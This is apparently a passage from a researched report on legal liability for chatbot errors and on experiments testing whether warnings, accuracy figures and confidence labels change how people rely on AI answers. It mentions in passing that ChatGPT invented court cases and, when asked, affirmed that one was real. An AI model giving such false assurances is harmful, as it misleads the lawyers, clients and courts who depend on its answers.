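A lawyer or doctor who uses AI owes duties that a warning or a contract with the software company does not remove. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Under the federal court rules, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, and asking the same chatbot again did not meet that requirement.

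Courts in several countries have since punished lawyers for similar filings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that judges treat such filings as professional failures to verify rather than excusable tool errors. They conclude from these cases and *Moffatt* that disclosing that errors are possible gives an organisation only limited protection.

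The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A well-tested tool may therefore need less checking, and an honest accuracy figure can help a lawyer decide how much. A lawyer who instead relied on an advertisement for "hallucination-free" citations would still have to answer to the judge for any false ones, and to a client who lost the case because of them. The lawyer could then try to recover any losses from the software company, as far as the contract allows.

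Better information can also increase a professional's responsibility. Pieces must now give hospitals documents about its software's limitations. A doctor who has read them has a weaker excuse for missing an error they describe than one who saw only a general warning. The documents could therefore both protect patients and help the company shift blame to the doctor.

### The EU's new product liability rules

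The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Unlike the Hangzhou court, it treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product. Both the developer of an AI system and a company that sells someone else's system under its own name count as manufacturers.

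A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product. An app advertised to "rule out a heart attack" creates a much higher expectation than one described as a way to prepare questions for a doctor. If both apps wrongly tell a user with chest pain to stay at home, the first is easier to call defective, even if they run on the same model.

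Warnings are also part of the presentation, so a clear statement of what an app can't do may lower what people can expect. But according to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a developer could not rely on terms of use like those Riehl accepted.

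The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial losses, damage to reputation, breaches of privacy, discrimination, and damage to property used only for business. None of the losses in the court cases above would qualify. Moffatt overpaid for a ticket, Wolf River lost contracts, Campact and the Munich publisher wanted to protect their reputations, and the perfume company wanted to protect its brands.

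Liability is also in some doubt when a false answer does cause injury, because the recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong medical answer is likewise only information. The injured user could reply that the horseradish advice was unrelated to the physical newspaper, whereas an AI system's function is to produce the answer. The user's argument seems stronger, especially for an app sold to give medical advice, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new rules.

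People who suffer only financial loss must use national contract or negligence law, consumer law, or another route. Individuals can sometimes use EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Li and colleagues mention that ChatGPT falsely said a Norwegian man had murdered his children.

### A travel firm and its refund rule

Suppose a travel firm's chatbot tells a customer that she can cancel a $600 trip for a full refund up to 48 hours before departure, when the actual deadline is 14 days. She books, falls ill, cancels three days before departure and gets nothing. She had been about to book a refundable $650 trip with another company, and would have got all her money back if the chatbot had answered correctly or not at all, so her loss is $600. If she would have booked the same trip anyway, her claim for negligent misrepresentation is much weaker, because the answer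 didn't affect her decision.

She could also argue that the chatbot's answer became a term of her contract. If she succeeded, the firm would owe her the refund no matter how carefully it had tested the chatbot.

If the firm made no claim about accuracy and gave no warning, her case resembles *Moffatt*. The firm wrote the refund rule, put the chatbot on its website and invited customers to ask it questions. Its best defence is evidence of careful testing. It could also argue that the correct rule was on another page, but that argument failed for Air Canada.

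*If the firm advertised the chatbot as "always accurate"*, it can hardly argue that she should have checked the answer. The claim also makes it easier to show a lack of care, since a firm that promises perfect accuracy without testing for it has been careless about the promise as well as the refund rule. Her loss is still $600, but a consumer agency can bring a case over the advertisement even if no customer has lost anything, and in some places she also has an additional claim under consumer protection law.

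If a warning appeared only in the terms and conditions, the firm would argue that the customer had agreed to verify everything. She would reply that nobody reads the terms before asking about a refund, and that unfair terms are often unenforceable under consumer law. A claim of "always accurate" at the top of the page would weaken the warning further.

*If a clear warning appeared beside the answer*, the result would depend on its wording. She could learn nothing about this answer from "AI can make mistakes", but she would know what to check and when if the warning said "Refund deadlines given here may be wrong. Check the refund page before you book" and included a link. A judge could well decide that she was careless to ignore the more specific warning. In many legal systems the judge could then reduce her award instead of rejecting the claim, so if the two sides were equally to blame she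 would receive $300. She would ask why the firm let its chatbot answer questions about refund deadlines when it knew the chatbot got them wrong. If the firm had also advertised "always accurate", it would have to explain which statement customers were supposed to believe.

In every version of this case, the developer is harder for the customer to hold liable than the travel firm. She has no contract with the developer, and the EU's product liability rules do not cover her lost $600. The travel firm can try to recover what it pays her from the developer, but the developer may have given the firm the same warning about errors that the firm gave her.

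### Should a warning shift the loss to the user?

The case for giving warnings legal weight is strongest for general-purpose assistants. Their developers can't review answers on every possible subject in advance, while users know which answers matter to them and can check those few. The Georgia court thought that a company could not operate a language model at all without some such limit on liability. The think tank AEI argues that *Walters* creates the right incentives for everyone by giving developers a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to verify what they publish. People who pay little or nothing for an assistant might also prefer one that is sometimes wrong to having none.

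Critics can answer that a company has less reason to spend money on accuracy if a cheap, general warning shifts the whole loss to the user. The argument for shifting the loss also assumes that people act on warnings, and researchers have tested that assumption in experiments on reliance.

A sensible rule would probably place the loss on whoever could have prevented the error with less effort. If 10,000 customers a year ask the travel firm about refunds and each spends two minutes checking the answer, the checking takes more than 330 hours. An employee could test the chatbot on 50 refund questions in a day, or simply have it quote the refund page. The firm should therefore bear most of the loss, whatever its warning says. The developer has a stronger case when someone asks a general chatbot an obscure question that nobody could have anticipated, the warning is plain and the company has not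 advertised the product as reliable. Neither version of the argument justifies leaving the loss with a business like Wolf River, which could not check the answers its customers were reading because it didn't know those answers existed.

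## Whether warnings and accuracy figures change how far people rely on AI

In experiments, general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" have had little measurable effect on how far people rely on AI answers. Information about a particular answer, or about where a product tends to fail, seems to help more, though the evidence is more limited. Almost all of this research was done in laboratories and online surveys, using tasks chosen by the researchers.

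### Doubting, checking and acting

Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone may doubt a chatbot's advice about a rash but follow it anyway because the clinic is closed. Someone else may check the advice, find a web page that repeats the mistake, and follow it with more confidence. Nearly all the experiments in their review measure reliance, but few directly measure doubt or checking. When a warning has no effect on reliance, it is therefore often unclear whether people ignored it, doubted the answer without checking, or checked and missed the error.

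The goal is appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Relying less on AI can lower accuracy when people can't tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user who can't tell which are wrong accepts 90. The user works out the other 10 alone and gets half of them right. On average, the user ends up with 77 right answers, 72 from the chatbot and 5 of their own. If a warning leads the user to accept only 75, with no better sense of which are wrong, the average falls to 72.5 (60 from the chatbot and 12.5 of their own). It falls because the user has replaced answers that were 80 percent likely to be right with answers that are 50 percent likely to be right.

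| What the user does with the 100 answers | Correct in the end |
|---|---|
| Accepts 90 at random, works out 10 alone | 77 |
| Accepts 75 at random, works out 25 alone | 72.5 |
| Accepts 75, works out 25 alone, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones | 82.5 |
| Accepts 75 at random, looks up 25 in a reliable source | 85 |

A warning therefore helps this user if it makes them doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones, or gets them to check the answers. Trusting every answer less helps only people whose own judgment is better than the chatbot's. If 40 of the 100 chatbot answers were right, cutting acceptance from 90 to 75 would raise the user's total of correct answers from 41 to 42.5.

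These totals give all mistakes equal weight. In the example with 80 right answers, the general warning still reduces the number of wrong answers the user accepts from 18 to 15. If the answers are about drug doses, and a user who rejects a right one only has to phone a pharmacist, the warning may be worthwhile despite the lower total.

### Experiments with general warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Some students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students switched 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3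 percent without it.

The title is stronger than these numbers support. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warning's effect on the odds of switching runs from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3 percent, that means a switching rate between roughly 8 and 32 percent, so the warning could have halved or doubled the rate. Students in both groups also took little of ChatGPT's advice, about half as much as people took from advisers in earlier research, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. Because the researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, switching was not clearly a mistake.

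One result hinted that the warning affected how students thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of those who weren't. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

#### A disclaimer that helped on one task

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used questions with known answers so they could tell whether participants were right to rely on AI advice. 400 American online workers answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time.

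One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it because the model might lack the full context. A third saw the advice with highlights on words in which the model had low confidence, and a fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

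| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer group did better on both measures. The ratio between the two rates was 1.62 with the disclaimer, compared with 1.17 with advice alone, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.04). This is the best result for a general warning in these experiments, but it could be luck, because it is the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons of that ratio. The groups' final scores on the logic questions also did not differ significantly. On the jars, the disclaimer made people give the advice less weight without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

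Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, which also made general distrust more useful than it would be with a more accurate chatbot. Highlighting raised the share of sensible decisions (following right advice or ignoring wrong advice) from 55 to 57 percent. If the advice had been right in 80 percent of these disagreements and people had behaved the same way, highlighting would have lowered that share from about 62 percent to 54, while the disclaimer would have raised it to 68. An intervention that seems harmless when tested with frequent errors could therefore leave people worse off when the chatbot is more accurate.

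The participants also judged their own decisions poorly. Across all the groups, their confidence in their logic answers rose more after they made a wrong decision about the advice than after they made a right one.

#### Lower trust with the same influence

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a disclaimer protects people from a misleading article. The first experiment had 603 American participants in six groups. Most read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. One group then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, but agreed with the article's position about as much as people who had seen no disclaimer. The data fitted "no effect" almost six times better than an effect.

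Another group first read a 174-word explanation of how AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts. They trusted AI-generated information less afterwards, but the article influenced their reasoning just as much. They had become more skeptical of AI in general but did not know what was wrong with the article's argument.

In a second experiment with 620 people, the researchers followed a similar article with a short note stating that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and describing common criticisms of the theory. The note reduced the article's influence. When people had also read a longer explanation of AI's weaknesses beforehand, the researchers detected no influence. A chatbot company can't use such notes for hallucinations because it would have to know which answers were false, and then it could correct them instead.

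#### Health advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The study can't show why, because the exchanges also differed in accuracy and tone, the disclaimers were worded differently, and participants only reported what they would do.

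It is more useful as a rough measure of how well people spot errors. For each of the five inaccurate pieces of advice, between 11 and 36 percent of participants agreed it was accurate. The researchers themselves decided which advice was inaccurate, without asking a clinician.

### Who checks the answers

A notice telling people to check can help only those who wouldn't have checked anyway. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no significant effect on who looked elsewhere.

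Checking therefore seems to be mostly a personal habit. A reminder adds nothing for people who always check, and people who never check would have to break a habit to follow it. Reminders may work best for the remaining 54 participants, about a quarter of the total, who checked some of the answers.

Consulting other AI tools made participants more accurate, but opening more websites did not. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread, so searching the web probably helps more with everyday questions. Still, telling people to check the answers is of little help if they don't know where to look.

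For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted plausible mistakes in a chatbot's help with a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan, and logged what 77 participants did on screen. Some of the people who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated over its answers and asked it follow-up questions, then accepted the mistakes anyway. They doubted the answers but checked them with the system that had produced them, much as one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did.

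People also describe themselves as more careful than they appear in these logs. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users, in which only 39 said they never verified an answer and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online. But in Yazan's experiment, nearly a third of participants opened no ordinary websites, although they had a search button next to the chatbot and earned a small bonus for each right answer. Both results could be true, because the survey asked about months of varied use and the experiment covered six questions. Even so, a regulator shouldn't rely on what people report about their own checking.

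### Accuracy figures and confidence labels

A general warning can only reduce people's reliance on AI, whereas an accuracy figure can reduce or increase it. The user in the earlier calculation should accept every answer from a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time and none from one that is right 40 percent of the time. With an accuracy figure from the same kind of task, the user can work out which case applies, but not which answers are wrong.

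Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested the effect of accuracy figures in 2019, before today's chatbots existed. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a machine-learning model. They followed the model more when the researchers stated a higher accuracy for it, but the stated figure mattered less once participants had seen how well the model performed.

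This result supports the FTC's presumption that performance claims are material, since the stated accuracy changed what people did. It also suggests that a false figure does the most damage when users never learn how often the product is wrong. A teacher who flags an essay with a text detector may never find out who wrote it, and so may never discover that the advertised 98 percent accuracy is false.

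#### Labels on individual answers

Much of the later research is about signals attached to individual answers. In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for its sources, source icons plus cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

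People rated the answer's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77 with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the signal changed ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of the correct 100. Most people evidently couldn't judge the content, and they were still fairly trusting when the signal showed low confidence.

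Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected trust. Each participant rated a single screenshot, so the results don't show whether a low-confidence label would make a patient call a pharmacist before taking the drug.

The team also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A required accuracy figure could cause the same confusion unless the notice explained what the percentage measured.

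#### Uncertainty in the wording

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from an invented, unreliable AI search engine. When its answers began "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect. Yazan and colleagues point out that participants were still less accurate overall than people who had no AI.

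In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues made the wording of each answer depend on the model's internal confidence, a number calculated from the model and normally hidden from users. People had tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. According to Blanchard and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A permanent notice can't have that effect because it is the same for every answer. But the method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and a model that is sure of a false answer would make that answer sound more convincing.

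### Sources, explanations and known weaknesses

Explanations can make overreliance worse. Blanchard and colleagues say the clearest evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong AI answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI linked to sources or when its faulty explanation contained visible contradictions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations make an answer feel complete and that sources make it easier to check.

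A source link can help users catch an error only if they open it. A lawyer who takes one of LexisNexis's "linked legal citations" as proof without reading the case won't notice if the case doesn't support the answer.

A company can also tell users where its product tends to fail. In 2023, Cabrera and colleagues tested this approach in experiments on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. People who were told where the AI tended to fail were better at catching its errors and at deciding when to rely on it.

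A description of where a product's errors are concentrated can help users decide which answers to check. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and that 12 of those errors are among its 20 answers about drug doses. A user who looks up the dose answers in a reliable source and accepts the rest ends up with 92 correct answers. A user who looks up 20 answers at random ends up with 84 on average. Pieces Technologies must already give hospitals this kind of information.

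People's own guesses about a chatbot's weaknesses are a poor substitute for a description based on test results. When Yazan's participants thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, they were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Warren's participants rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics, but were not noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers may therefore reinforce a caution that many people already have, while a description based on test results could give them new information.

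### Why a model's score does not predict its users' results

Buyers could expect far too much from a chatbot even if its developer accurately reported that it identifies the right medical condition in 95 percent of test cases. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

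| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots did no better than the control group. One likely reason is that a model tested alone gets the whole case description, while a person with a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and then pick the right suggestion from the reply. A standard warning such as "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't fix this, because someone who gets a poor answer after forgetting to mention a stiff neck still wouldn't know what they left out.

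All three models are now old, and current ones may ask better questions, so the gap could be smaller today. A benchmark that tests the model alone can't show whether the gap has shrunk. The evidence a seller needs therefore depends on the claim. The model's own score could support the claim that it "identifies conditions from complete case notes", but a seller who says it "helps you find out what's wrong" needs to test it with people who are trying to do that.

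### Warnings that compete with marketing

Companies that warn users about errors usually also advertise how good their products are. Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its answers as checked, which could cancel the effect of a disclaimer. This is plausible, but the experiments described here hardly test it.

Spearing and colleagues gave one group a passage praising AI systems and their safeguards before the misleading article. The passage increased neither trust in AI nor the article's influence. But no group saw both the praise and the disclaimer, and one paragraph in a survey is a poor test of the effect of years of advertising.

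Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, combined disclaimers with persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" and found no clear effect of either. With 52 participants, the study is far too small to settle the question, and participants rated short paragraphs without ever using a chatbot. The measure also looks unreliable, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.1 out of 5, almost as high as people who had seen one.

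A chatbot's tone may also affect how far people rely on it. About half of Yazan's participants used a chatbot that added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", while the others used a neutral one. People agreed with the friendly chatbot's wrong answers more often. The effect was modest, but companies choose their chatbots' tone deliberately, and users see no notice that a friendly answer is no more likely to be right.

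Researchers could test whether advertising weakens a warning by dividing people into four groups. Before using a chatbot on the same tasks, each group would see an advertisement calling it reliable, a warning, both or neither. Suppose the warning cut acceptance of wrong answers from 50 to 44 percent among people who had not seen the advertisement, but only from 58 to 57 percent among those who had. A court would then have good reason, based on evidence rather than a guess, to give the warning less weight when the company had advertised its product as reliable.

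### Do the results apply to legally required notices?

Kıyak's and Spearing's teams both tested ChatGPT's own warning, which is worded almost the same as the notice Mistral agreed to display in Italy, so their results are worth taking seriously. But a required notice differs from an experimental one in ways that could make it more or less effective.

Many participants were probably already familiar with the warning. About 70 percent of Bo's participants used AI chatbots at least once a month, and ChatGPT has long displayed its disclaimer to everyone. Experiments that add the warning therefore mostly test the effect of a reminder. A first warning might have more effect on users who don't know that a chatbot can make things up, the group the Italian authority was concerned about.

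The experiments also did not measure whether people check AI answers against other sources, which is what the notice is meant to encourage. Bo and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, and Blanchard and colleagues classify all three main experiments on general warnings as studies of reliance alone. If a notice led more people to look up a dose before taking a drug, these experiments would have missed its main benefit.

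Required notices probably become less effective with repetition. Bo's participants saw the disclaimer on four answers in about ten minutes, while a regular user may see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues mention alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary, and expect static disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users.

The experiments are also too small to detect a modest effect. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 56 to 51 percent in the share of wrong answers that people accept, researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group, with one answer per person. Bo and colleagues had about 100 per group. Yet a fall of that size would mean that people accept 50,000 fewer of every million wrong answers.

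A regulator therefore shouldn't expect a general notice to prevent much harm, and a court shouldn't assume that someone who saw one was cautious. The evidence is too weak to show that general notices are useless, and they cost almost nothing, so requiring them is still reasonable where users might not otherwise be told that the product makes errors. A regulator that requires a notice has better reason to ask for one that names the product's weaknesses and links to a source, although that advice also comes from experiments.

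Field studies of how people respond to hallucinations are rare, according to Blanchard and colleagues, and a new disclosure rule is a good opportunity to run one. When DeepSeek changed its notices in Italy, researchers with access to anonymized logs could have compared its users in Italy and Spain before and after the change. Suppose users in both countries opened a source after 6 percent of medical answers before the change, and that figure then rose to 9 percent in Italy and 8 percent in Spain. The notice would account for about one percentage point of Italy's increase.

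The first accuracy declarations under the EU's AI Act are due in December 2027. That leaves a year to record how often staff at banks, schools and employers overrule their software, and how often they are right to, before they see the declared figures.
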